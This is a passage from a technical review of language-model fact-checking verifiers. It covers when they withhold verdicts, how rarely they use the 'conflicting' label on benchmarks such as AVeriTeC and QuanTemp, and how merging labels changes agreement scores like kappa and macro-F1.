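| Pages in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
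| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% |

Reversing the order of the same two pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B answered yes if it read the correct page first and no if it read the incorrect page first, with a confidence of almost 1 both times. A confidence threshold would therefore release whichever answer the page order produced.

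The researchers therefore trained a small statistical model, called a conflict detector, to estimate the risk that an answer was wrong despite high confidence. Its inputs were the language model's uncertainty and numerical representations of the question and pages. The combined score is half the confidence minus half the estimated risk. For example, an answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a risk of 0.6 scores 0.175. One with a confidence of 0.8 and a risk of 0.1 scores 0.35, so the system would release it first even though the language model was less confident in it.

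When both pages were present and the incorrect one came first, the combined score gave higher accuracy than confidence alone, by 3.6 percentage points at 75% coverage, 10.4 at 50% and 14.4 at 25%. With only the incorrect page, the gains were larger, ranging from 7.2 to 33.4 points. In that condition, selecting answers by confidence alone had been slightly less accurate than answering every question.

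These results are promising, but Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each arrangement of pages. When a verifier searches the web, nothing indicates whether the first page is the incorrect one. The gains were also large when the prompt contained a single incorrect page, and so no disagreement between pages, which shows that the detector detects likely mistakes in general.

Models also have difficulty detecting conflicts. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a benchmark of 3,602 questions, models mistook 34.9% of substantive conflicts for merely apparent ones and 29.7% of apparent conflicts for compatible evidence. A verifier that withholds a verdict only when it detects a substantive conflict would therefore give some verdicts it should have withheld.

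A simpler precaution would be to run the verifier twice, with the sources in opposite orders, and withhold the verdict if it changes. This would catch the cholesterol example without any training, but not a verifier that prefers the same wrong source in both orders.

### A comparison on fixed evidence

The research group that traced some fact-checking errors to a program's own rules also tested withholding directly, in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). They selected 300 AVeriTeC claims, of which 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 lacked enough evidence and 45 had conflicting evidence. For each claim, every procedure received the same passages, usually eight, and could not search for more. The passages mixed the annotators' evidence for that claim with evidence written for other claims.

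The researchers compared three procedures. In one, a single judge read the passages and chose one of the four AVeriTeC labels. In another, the same judge chose a label five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

In the multi-role procedure, an advocate proposed findings for or against the claim, and a challenger looked for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Each finding had to quote a passage, and code checked that the quotation was real. An auditor then judged what the quotation established, without seeing whether the other roles had offered it as support or refutation. The code accepted a finding only if the auditor's judgment matched how the finding had been offered, and derived the verdict from the accepted findings. If it accepted none, the procedure withheld its verdict, which the researchers scored as "not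 enough evidence".

With the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 in every role, the single judge was right on 186 claims, the vote on 196 and the multi-role procedure on 164. Other assignments of models to the roles gave 153 to 164 correct verdicts. The multi-role procedure scored lower mainly because it withheld a verdict on almost half the claims. When it gave one, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the single judge.

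The multi-role procedure tended to withhold verdicts on harder claims. The single judge was right on 73% of the claims that the procedure decided, but on only 48% of those it left undecided. However, the procedure also withheld verdicts on 63 claims that the judge had labelled correctly.

In the totals, a withheld verdict counts as a mistake unless the evidence was insufficient. The results are different with Chow's penalties. In the table below, the penalty is 10 for each wrong verdict and 2 for each claim that a procedure left undecided, and a judge's "not enough evidence" counts as undecided.

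| Procedure | Right, out of 300 | Decided | Wrong among decided | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge, 9B | 186 | 203 | 50 | 694 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 212 | 49 | 666 |
| Multi-role procedure, 9B | 164 | 166 | 36 | 628 |
| Single judge, 27B | 156 | 146 | 28 | 588 |

The larger judge has the fewest correct labels but the lowest cost. Sending all 300 claims to a person, with no verifier, would cost 600, which is less than any of the other three procedures. But if a wrong verdict cost only 5, the vote of five would have the lowest cost. The sample also contains far more conflicting claims and claims without enough evidence than AVeriTeC as a whole, which makes every procedure look worse than it might in ordinary use. Still, the example shows that a designer can't tell from accuracy alone whether a verifier withholds too often.

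Some verdicts were withheld for poor reasons. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, but the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three of the single judges answered "refuted", but every version of the multi-role procedure withheld its verdict. In one version, the auditor accepted the refutation, but a rule blocked it because the claim didn't specify a period.

In other cases, the right amount of caution is debatable. One claim was that two men, identified by name, had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence confirmed the crime and the sentences but not the names. The 9B judge returned "supported", which matched the annotators' verdict, while the 27B judge returned "not enough evidence". An editor about to print the names would prefer the 27B judge's verdict, though "supported" would better serve a reader checking whether the event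 happened.

Withholding a verdict does much less harm when another procedure can supply one. The researchers also combined two procedures, using the multi-role verdict when there was one and the single judge's verdict otherwise. With the 9B model, this gave 195 correct labels, about the same as the vote, and used a similar amount of computing. It corrected some of the judge's mistakes but also overturned seven of its correct verdicts.

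### Conflicting claims and missing evidence

Every method did poorly on the 45 conflicting claims. The 9B judge labelled seven correctly, the vote six and the 27B judge one. No version of the multi-role procedure labelled any correctly. The procedure returns "conflicting" only when it has accepted findings on both sides and nothing in the evidence resolves them. Only two of the 958 verdicts it issued across the study were "conflicting".

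A score of 0 out of 45 is less damning for a procedure that can withhold a verdict. If the procedure passes a conflicting claim to a person, it doesn't take a side, but the scoring still counts this as wrong. To measure how well withholding handles conflicts, evaluators should count separately how often the verifier recognises the conflict, takes a side, or passes the claim on.

Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the annotators' evidence and left only the passages written for other claims. An ideal verifier would almost never decide a claim without that evidence, but the procedures decided 7% to 14% of the 300 claims. The 9B judge decided 43 and the 27B judge decided 21. The multi-role procedure decided 38 with the 9B model in every role and 25 with a 27B auditor.

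Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts matched the reference label. Some of the passages may have been relevant by chance, and the models may have remembered some facts. But checking that a quotation is real doesn't establish that it concerns the claim. For example, one claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and an unrelated passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. The advocate and the challenger both quoted the passage as a refutation, the 9B auditor agreed, and the procedure returned "refuted".

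### Does withholding just move the work?

Critics object that withholding can make a weak verifier look reliable. A verifier that decides only the easiest 5% of cases may have a very low selective error rate but be almost useless. A verifier can also withhold a verdict when the evidence is complete, as happened with the claim about Kenya and in the earlier study of fact-checking errors by Pavlíček and colleagues. A withheld verdict alone doesn't show whether the verifier misread the case or no careful reader could have decided it.

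Reviewers may also receive more cases than they can handle. If a verifier checking 10,000 companies passed cases on at the rates Li and colleagues measured, reviewers would receive between 2,500 and 7,400 cases, or roughly 200 to 600 hours of work at five minutes each. The cases will often be difficult, too. In the study by Jung and colleagues, people agreed less on cases where the models withheld a verdict than on cases the models decided, so passing a case to one person may not settle it.

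Supporters can answer the first complaint by always reporting coverage with the selective error rate, and by comparing verifiers at the same coverage. They can also ask reviewers to judge a random sample of withheld cases using the same evidence. If the reviewers quickly reach the same clear verdict on most of them, the verifier is withholding too much, but if they find real conflicts or gaps in the evidence, withholding was justified.

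The second complaint is mainly about setting the threshold. In his 1957 paper, Chow also considers minimizing errors when the share of rejected cases is fixed. If reviewers have time for only 20 of the 100 companies in the earlier example, the verifier should send them the 20 with the lowest confidence. It would then make 10 mistakes, compared with 18 if it decided all 100. Chow's rule also sends fewer cases to review when a backlog makes each review more expensive. If the cost rises from 2 to 4, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

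A designer can further reduce reviewers' workload by having the verifier record why it withheld a verdict. A program can then try another search or a stronger model before sending the case to a reviewer, so reviewers mostly get cases where good sources still disagree.

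## Whether models use the conflicting label when they should

A graded scheme helps only if the verifier picks the right label. On public fact-checking benchmarks, most systems rarely pick "conflicting", and few are better than chance at recognizing when it applies.

### Benchmark scores for the conflicting label

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on four datasets. Two of them, AVeriTeC and ClimateFEVER (a set of claims about the climate), have a conflicting label. The paper's summary reports F1 scores of 0.00 to 0.20 on that label, although one system in the detailed results reached 0.22. The table shows a selection of the results.

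| System | What it read | AVeriTeC | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | nothing | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| DistilRoBERTa, a small trained model | claim only | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | claim only | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SANCTUARY | claim and evidence | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| AIC CTU | claim and evidence | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | claim and evidence | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | claim and evidence | 0.00 | 0.00 |

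The program with the highest score on each dataset was trained on claims and their labels and given no evidence. It therefore can't detect disagreement between sources, and can only learn what kind of claim tends to get the conflicting label.

Some of the failures probably came from the search, since a system that retrieved only one side had no conflict to report. The Llama models also date from 2024. Usmanova and colleagues gave the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 the annotators' evidence for 63 AVeriTeC claims, and it labelled 87.3% of them correctly. However, they did not publish a separate score for the conflicting claims.

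*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a 2025 competition among seven systems. Two systems scored 0.06 on conflicting claims and the other five scored zero. Only 17 of the 1,000 test claims had the conflicting label, so a score of 0.06 amounts to one claim. The score is also stricter than F1, because a correct label counted only if the system had found more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. Even on refuted claims, the systems averaged only 0.28.

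Poor retrieval doesn't explain everything, though. Members of the competing teams and two volunteers labelled a sample of cases themselves, using the same evidence that the systems had found. Where they judged the evidence conflicting, the systems had answered "refuted" 65% of the time, "supported" 24% and "conflicting" 6%. The percentages suggest that there were only about 17 such cases.

### Rarity and vagueness

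The conflicting label is hard to learn because it is rare. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) describes an attempt to train a separate classifier to recognise conflicting claims. The attempt failed because fewer than 7% of the training claims had the label.

Because conflicting claims are rare, competitors also have a reason to ignore the label. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024) describes a system whose developers dropped both "conflicting" and "not enough evidence" because they reasoned that another guess would always score better. On 200 claims, versions with two labels were right 70.5% to 72% of the time. A version with four labels was right 41.5% of the time, with an F1 of only 0.07 on conflicting claims.

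*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up system in the 2025 competition. The team chose its model by accuracy because the competition's score depended on it. The three candidate models had almost the same macro-F1, about 0.38. A low score on the conflicting label can therefore reflect what developers tried to maximise as well as what their models could do.

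But models also underuse the conflicting label where it is common. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes 15,514 claims about numbers and dates from the QuanTemp dataset, 23% of them labelled conflicting. On the related QuanTemp++ dataset, *OpenFC* (2026) reports F1 scores for that label of 0.02 for GPT-5.4, 0.08 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 found fewer than 1% of the conflicting claims, but was right 82% of the time when it used the label. With search tools, it found 9% of the conflicting claims.

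The vagueness of the "conflicting" label may explain some of the errors models make with it. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) reports that the competition, which used numerical claims, applied the label to evidence that was ambiguous, partially supportive or contradictory. QuanTemp's "conflicting" label also includes ratings such as "mostly true". A model that answers "supported" to a mostly true claim is therefore wrong by the dataset's labels, but many readers would agree with that answer.

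AVeriTeC's label also covers claims that are true but misleading, which causes similar problems. In one example from Usmanova and colleagues, the reference label is "conflicting" although the evidence contains only one side. The researchers had two Claude models review 40 errors from the four datasets, and both models attributed 38% of them to mistaken or debatable labels. Most of the debatable AVeriTeC cases were on the boundary between "conflicting" and "refuted".

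### Taking a side with both sides in the prompt

Xu's tests avoid several of these problems because the judges received the annotators' evidence and a prompt that defined the conflicting label at length. After testing the panel of three judges, Xu gave the same claims and prompt to four other models, one at a time. In a further test, Xu used a neutral prompt that explained each of the four labels in a few words and gave no examples.

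| Judge | Took a side on conflicting claims, full prompt | Took a side on conflicting claims, neutral prompt | Correct on supported and refuted claims, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 68% |

With the full prompt, the judges still labeled 21% to 48% of conflicting claims as supported or refuted. Mistral Small 4 had the lowest rate, but it also labeled 18% of the supported and refuted claims as conflicting, so a low rate in the first column isn't enough to make a model a good verifier.

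The judges' ranking also depends on the data. On the claims that Xu made by joining Wikipedia sentences, gpt-oss-120b had the lowest rate (24%) and the two proprietary models had the highest (38%).

An intermediate prompt kept the definition of "conflicting" and the instruction not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted", but left out the list of situations and the three worked examples. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate stayed at 29.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance. The rate rose to 61.7% for gpt-oss-120b and 46.7% for Mistral Small 4. The two proprietary models apparently needed only the definition and the instruction, while the two open-weight models also relied on the examples.

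The detailed instructions probably lead models to label more supported or refuted claims as conflicting. Xu writes that they produced fewer of these false conflict labels than the neutral prompt did, but the paper's figures seem to show the opposite. Changing to neutral wording reportedly reduced false conflict labels by 2 to 15 per 100 supported or refuted claims, depending on the judge. That would be expected, since the detailed instructions encourage use of the label.

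With the full prompt, the judges also took a side on 8.6% to 28.6% of the 35 AVeriTeC claims that lacked enough evidence. That is less often than on conflicting claims, but 35 claims are too few to establish a difference for every judge. On the Wikipedia claims, three of the four judges took a side more often when evidence was missing than when it conflicted. The fourth, GPT-5.6 Terra, did so equally often in both cases.

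This suggests that models generally tend to avoid both labels that take no side. Confusion between the two labels seems to be a smaller problem. The three-judge panel answered "conflicting" for 77% of the conflicting claims but for only 14% of those with insufficient evidence.

Xu mentions one possible cause, that training and evaluation reward a lucky guess more than admitting uncertainty. The shared task rewarded guesses in much the same way, but Xu didn't test whether training has this effect.

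### The face-mask claim

For example, the panel judged the claim that face masks cause hypoxia "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, despite the instruction not to reduce mixed cases to "refuted". The evidence refutes the claim for healthy people, but one passage says that long use of an N-95 mask could raise carbon dioxide levels in patients with lung disease.

That confidence is understandable if the judges were assessing whether the claim is mostly false. It reflects how strongly they favored a verdict, and it can be high even when there is evidence against that verdict. In the main comparison, Xu tried confidence thresholds of up to 0.95, and none would have blocked the verdict.

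"Refuted" is also easier to defend here than the dataset's label implies. A raised carbon dioxide level is a different problem from a shortage of oxygen, so a doctor might say the passage about lung patients describes a related risk but doesn't support the claim. If so, the best verdict might be "refuted" with a warning for those patients in the explanation.

A clearer case from Xu is the claim that "chain migration" lets an immigrant bring dozens of relatives to the United States. According to the evidence, a citizen can't directly sponsor an aunt, uncle or cousin, but a naturalised citizen can sponsor a parent, who can later sponsor the citizen's siblings. The claim is false if it means direct sponsorship and may be true if it includes these later steps. The panel answered "refuted" with a confidence of 0.91, which doesn't reflect the second reading.

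### Do the judges notice the conflict?

A judge might take a side because it failed to detect the opposing evidence, or because it detected that evidence and chose a side anyway. To find out which, Xu showed each judge the claim and evidence again in a new conversation, without its earlier verdict or the list of labels. The judge had to identify whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and to quote a passage for each.

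Xu decided in advance to trust a judge's answers only if it said yes for at least 70% of the claims it had labelled conflicting and for fewer than half of the supported and refuted claims it had judged correctly. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 met both conditions. The other two judges said yes for only 56% and 54% of the claims they had labelled conflicting, so the test is inconclusive for them.

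| Claims | GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides | Claude Sonnet 5 found both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting, but the judge had taken a side | 29 of 44 (66%) | 28 of 45 (62%) |
| Supported or refuted, and the judge was right | 7.5% | 11.6% |

Both models therefore found the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had taken a side. They rarely said yes when the evidence pointed one way, and did so for only 14% and 12% of the claims with insufficient evidence, so the question didn't simply prompt them to say yes.

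The test shows that the two models can usually find the opposing passages when asked, but not that they had detected the conflict while choosing their verdicts. In the remaining third of cases, the models didn't identify the conflict even when asked.

In another experiment, Xu had each judge list the evidence for and against the claim, then give its verdict with that list in the prompt. When GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on a conflicting claim, its list included opposing evidence in 18 of 27 cases. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 23 of 33. The typical list had two opposing items. In these cases, the prompt contained the opposing evidence, in the model's own words, when the model gave its verdict.

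The experiment doesn't show why the models took a side. They may have assessed the opposing items as minor, which would make some of these cases disagreements with the annotators about what counts as material evidence. They may also have chosen a direction early and given the list little weight.

Xu also found almost no sign of uncertainty in the probabilities that gpt-oss-120b gave to each possible verdict. The model always gave its chosen verdict a probability of at least 0.99998. In all 57 cases where it took a side on a conflicting claim, "conflicting" wasn't among the 20 most likely continuations.

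This happened because the prompt required a few sentences of reasoning before the verdict, and that reasoning had already determined the answer by the time the model reached the verdict field. A designer who wants to turn label probabilities into a graded score should therefore check whether the model writes its reasoning first, because the score may then be close to 0 or 1 even when the evidence is divided.

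### What each remedy costs

If models can find a conflict when asked, an obvious remedy is to make them list the evidence on both sides before every verdict. The table shows the results of Xu's test of this, counting only claims with a usable verdict in both runs.

| Judge | Took a side on conflicting claims | Change in unwarranted verdicts | Change in false conflict labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% → 18.0% | 17 fewer | 11 more |
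| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% → 22.1% | 12 fewer | 3 more |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% → 38.9% | 14 fewer | no change |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% → 25.0% | 5 more | 5 fewer |

Only gpt-oss-120b clearly improved without giving more false conflict labels. GPT-5.6 Terra's false conflict labels rose from 9 to 20 among 100 supported and refuted claims, so it seems to have become more likely to use the label in general. Claude Sonnet 5's three extra false labels and both of Mistral Small 4's changes could be due to chance.

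The trade-off would be much worse with the AVeriTeC test set's mix of claims. At the same rates, listing the evidence first would lead GPT-5.6 Terra to give about 7 fewer unwarranted verdicts and about 96 more false conflict labels per 1,000 claims.

Xu tested other remedies on the three-judge panel, where a majority vote can hide a conflict. In 13 of the 27 unwarranted verdicts for which all three votes were available, one judge declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. In the other 14, all three judges took the same side, so no voting rule could have prevented these verdicts.

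In one case, a panel of three judges checked the claim that waving the British flag will lead to arrest for breach of the peace. According to the evidence, people can't be arrested for waving the flag, but the police in Northern Ireland treat putting up loyalist flags in mixed areas as a matter of public order. Two judges answered "refuted" and outvoted the third, which answered "conflicting", so the panel returned "refuted" with a confidence of 0.89.

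A designer can keep a minority verdict of "conflicting" from being outvoted by returning "conflicting" whenever any judge does. They can also withhold a verdict when confidence is below a threshold, as under Chow's rule. Xu also tried a structural veto, in which a separate model splits the claim into parts and labels the evidence on each part as supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient. If the evidence on any part is mixed, a program changes a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" to "conflicting".

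| Method | Took a side on conflicting claims | Correct on supported and refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any judge says so | 10.0% | 67% |
| Withhold below a confidence of 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
| Structural veto | 10.0% | 65% |
| Veto and threshold together | 6.0% | 56% |

Each of the three single remedies prevents 12 or 13 unwarranted verdicts on 150 conflicting claims but loses 11 to 13 correct verdicts on 100 other claims. When the threshold removes a correct verdict, it leaves the claim undecided, so a person can still get it right. The other two remedies mostly mislabel such claims as conflicting.

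The panel's confidence scores overlap too much to reliably separate unwarranted verdicts, where it took a side on a conflicting claim, from verdicts that correctly took a side on other claims. Average confidence was 0.90 for the unwarranted verdicts and 0.93 for the correct ones. More than half of the unwarranted verdicts had a confidence of at least 0.90.

The structural veto does use the content of the evidence, and it would have changed the face-mask verdict to "conflicting". But it flagged only 13 of the panel's 28 unwarranted verdicts and also flagged 21 of the 100 supported and refuted claims. One false alarm was the claim that the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness routine. The evidence overwhelmingly supported the claim, but the separate model marked a minor part of it as mixed.

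In another case, the claim was that the actor Shazad Latif is of Pakistani descent. One sentence mentioned mixed Pakistani descent and the other mixed South Asian descent. Xu counts the veto as a success, but the sentences don't obviously conflict, since someone of Pakistani descent is also of South Asian descent.

Combining the veto with the threshold prevented more unwarranted verdicts than any other method, but it also lost more correct ones. When Xu chose settings at which the combination and the threshold alone took a side equally often, the combination did slightly better at one setting and slightly worse at another. Xu also calculated each method's value under several sets of penalties for mistakes. The combination had the highest value when taking a side on a conflicting claim was penalized more than any other wrong verdict. When the two kinds of mistake were penalized equally, it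 lost its advantage on AVeriTeC.

### How far the rates can be trusted

The hosting service can also affect how often a model takes a side. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and claims, and with settings meant to remove randomness. The two services returned the same verdict for only 217 of 279 claims. On the conflicting claims, the model took a side 48.3% of the time on one service and 38.8% on the other.

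That gap could be partly chance, and the paper reports only one run on each service. But it is as large as this model's improvement from listing the evidence first. On conflicting claims, 28 verdicts changed from a side to "conflicting" on the second service, and only 5 changed the other way. A designer who tests an open-weight model on one service and then switches to another should repeat the test.

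The study also gave every judge evidence that annotators had selected, so its rates don't measure how often a verifier takes a side after its own search. A verifier might do so more often if its search returns only one side, or if the opposing passage is deep in a long page. But the dates and publishers of real pages sometimes justify taking a side.

A more basic problem is that nobody has independently confirmed the conflicting labels. AVeriTeC reports how often annotators agreed across all four labels, but gives no separate figure for "conflicting". Xu, the study's only author, planned a human review but completed only a 20-claim trial, in which the two reviewers often disagreed. A careful person may therefore also give some of the "unwarranted" verdicts, as with the face masks.

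This problem affects the comparisons between prompts less, because the same questionable labels count against a judge under both wordings. Bad labels alone probably don't explain why GPT-5.6 Terra's rate doubled when only the instructions changed. The rates are much less certain. A designer who needs to know how often a verifier will miss a conflict would have to collect examples from the verifier's own searches and have people label them.

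## Whether higher agreement on two labels means more reliable verdicts

Sharma et al. and Huang et al. both found that language models matched people's verdicts more closely once "partially satisfied" counted as "not satisfied". This higher agreement doesn't by itself show that two labels make a verifier more reliable, because merging labels raises some measures of agreement automatically, and random guessing also scores better when there are fewer labels. A fair comparison has to allow for both effects and specify what "reliable" means.

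### What merging does to agreement

Suppose two raters label 100 companies "met", "partially met" or "not met", and give the same label to 70 of them. If a researcher counts every "partially met" as "not met", the raters still agree on those 70. They now also agree on any company that one rater called "partially met" and the other "not met". Merging labels can raise raw agreement but never lower it. Merging all three into one would produce 100% agreement, but the label would no longer tell readers anything about a company.

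In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), crowd workers judged statements that PolitiFact had rated on six levels. When the researchers grouped those levels into three or two, the agreement between the crowd and PolitiFact's experts looked clearer, even though the workers' judgments had not changed.

Cohen's kappa is less predictable, because combining categories can raise or lower it (*Inter-Coder Agreement for Nominal Scales*, 2012). Merging usually reduces both the raters' actual disagreement and the disagreement expected by chance, and kappa falls if the expected disagreement shrinks by a larger proportion.

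The version of kappa that treats all labels as equally likely has a different weakness. Adding a label that nobody uses increases it. For two raters who agree on 71% of cases, this kappa is 0.61 with four labels and 0.64 with an unused fifth. Therefore, a kappa for two labels and a kappa for three are hard to compare without knowing which labels the raters confused.

### Allowing for random guessing

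Macro-F1 also depends on the number of labels. Suppose a verifier guesses at random among k equally common labels. For each label, about 1/k of its guesses are right, and it finds about 1/k of the cases where that label is correct. Precision, recall and F1 are all about 1/k, so macro-F1 is about 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with three. Macro-F1 stays about the same when some labels are more common than others, if the verifier guesses each label as often as that label occurs.

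Scores from the two schemes can be compared by rescaling each score F as (F − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where k is the number of labels, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. In the study by Huang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.893 with two labels and 0.806 with three. Rescaled, these scores are 0.786 and 0.709, so the gap shrinks from 8.7 points to 7.7. The table shows all the published scores rescaled this way, with those of Sharma and colleagues first averaged over their three research systems.

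| Study | Judge | Gap between two and three labels | Gap after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-5 | 17.7 points | 12.7 points |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.5 points | 17.4 points |
| Sharma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4 points | 12.9 points |
| Huang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen 3.8 Max | 12.2 points | 10.3 points |
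| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.5 points | 28.5 points |

After rescaling to account for guessing, the gap between two-label and three-label scores shrinks for five of the six judges but doesn't disappear for any. It grows for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because that model's three-label score was low even compared with guessing. In the PolitiFact study by Sahitaj and colleagues, which prompted the model separately for each scheme, the best model's rescaled score is 0.49 with two labels and 0.33 with three. Guessing therefore explains only a modest part of the advantage of two labels.

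Rescaling is only an illustration, since it lines up the ends of the scale but doesn't make the tasks equally hard. The gain from merging labels also depends on whether "partial" is merged with "full" or with "none".

### One set of labels, merged in two ways

The TREC data allow a direct test because Thakur and colleagues had labels from both GPT-4o and a human judge for 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a passage. The table shows how often each combination of labels occurred. Five of the nine percentages come from the paper's text, and the other four follow from its label totals.

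| | GPT-4o: full support | GPT-4o: partial support | GPT-4o: no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: full support | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Human: partial support | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| Human: no support | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

Thakur and colleagues did not calculate agreement for either yes-or-no version of these labels, but both results follow from the percentages above.

| Labels compared | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Macro-F1 |
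|---|---|---|---|
| Full, partial and none | 56% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Full support against the rest | 74% | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Any support against none | 75% | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The last two rows reuse the original judgments. Even so, counting partial support as "no" raises macro-F1 from 0.54 to 0.73, about the size of the gain Sharma and colleagues found.

The two merges remove almost the same amount of disagreement. Counting partial support as "no" removes disagreement on the 17.9% of pairs where one judge chose partial support and the other no support. Counting partial support as "yes" ("any support") removes it on the 18.7% split between full and partial support. Raw agreement is therefore slightly higher for "any support", but kappa is much lower.

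Chance agreement accounts for the difference. The human judges found at least some support in 65% of pairs and GPT-4o did in 82%, so at those rates they would agree on 60% of pairs by chance. If only full support counts as yes, chance agreement is 51%. When any support counts as yes, most of the apparent improvement over three labels comes from both judges saying yes more often.

In the most common disagreement, at 15.1% of pairs, the human chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes chose partial support when a passage shared the sentence's theme but supported nothing in it. Counting partial support as "no" hides these mistakes, but they would still affect a user who wants to know whether a source supports a claim at all.

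Weighted kappa is a fairer measure of agreement on the three labels. If a one-step disagreement counts half as much as a two-step one, weighted kappa is 0.43. This falls between the two binary results of 0.37 and 0.47 because a one-step disagreement crosses one of the two boundaries between labels and a two-step disagreement crosses both. By this measure, the three-label verdicts are about as reliable as the two yes-or-no verdicts they contain. The ordinary kappa of 0.33 is lower because it counts two labels as disagreeing fully if they fall on opposite sides of either boundary.

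Merging labels can also reduce kappa. For another 4,165 pairs, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. The same calculation gives a kappa of 0.57 with three labels, 0.65 for full support against the rest, and 0.53 for any support against none. A researcher who tested only the last split would conclude that two labels are less reliable than three.

### Third labels that cost little

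In some studies, adding a third label barely affects agreement. In *SLR-EVAL* (2026), AI agents look for flaws in 58 real design proposals for open-source software and suggest changes. Three language models then judge whether each agent's answer satisfies the points that the projects' own reviewers raised. Each model judges all 39,698 pairs of an answer and a point three times, giving nine judgments per pair. The three-label version separates "contradicted" points from other unsatisfied ones.

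| Measure | Satisfied or not | With "contradicted" as a third label |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two judgments | 94.1% | 92.3% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.836 | 0.819 |
| All nine judgments identical | 85.8% | 81.5% |

Having "contradicted" as a separate label lowers agreement only slightly, partly because the label is rare. Calculated from the two kappas, its share of judgments is only about 4.5%, so even poor agreement on it would hardly have lowered the averages. By the same calculation, a second judgment matched a "contradicted" one at most about 80% of the time, compared with 87% for "satisfied".

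Some contradictions were easier to recognize than others. In one task, an agent proposed that a list of settings should never change, although the reviewers had agreed that some of them could. All nine judgments of this proposal were "contradicted". The agent also suggested postponing a safeguard that the reviewers had required for the next release, but only three of the nine judgments of this suggestion were "contradicted".

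These results don't show that a partial label would lower agreement equally little. The judges are told to give partial coverage no credit, so partial cases count as unsatisfied in both versions. The label that was tested also describes a conflict between an agent's answer and the reviewers' decision, which is easier to define than a conflict among several web pages.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a partial label on medical answers. Fourteen language models answered 222 questions from clinical guidelines and attached word-for-word quotations to their claims. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged how much of each claim the quotations supported. One model wrote that a patient should be advised to take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the aspirin and its purpose but not the 12 weeks, so the claim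 was only partially supported.

Two of the study's authors labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's labels. Their published tables show every combination of labels, so the effect of merging labels can be calculated too. "None" includes the few contradicted claims.

| Raters compared | Kappa, three labels | Kappa, full against the rest | Kappa, any support against none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
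| First person and model | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Second person and model | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Counting "partial" as "no" raises kappa by only 0.02 to 0.03, and counting it as "yes" lowers kappa in two of the three comparisons. With 70 claims, changing one or two labels could shift kappa by this much. But there is no sign of the large gain seen in the TREC data.

### Why the same middle label behaves differently

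One might expect the studies with high agreement to have clearer labels. The table compares where each scheme puts partial cases and contradictions.

| Study | Partial coverage | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | "partial support" | no label of its own |
| Sharma and colleagues | "partially satisfied" | no label of its own |
| *SLR-EVAL* | counts as unsatisfied | "contradicted" |
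| Zhang and colleagues | "partially supported" | "contradicted", merged with "not supported" to measure agreement |

The clinical study defines partial support almost exactly as TREC does. Yet kappa between a person and the model on three labels was about 0.33 at TREC and at least 0.81 in the clinical study, so the definition of partial support can't explain the difference in agreement.

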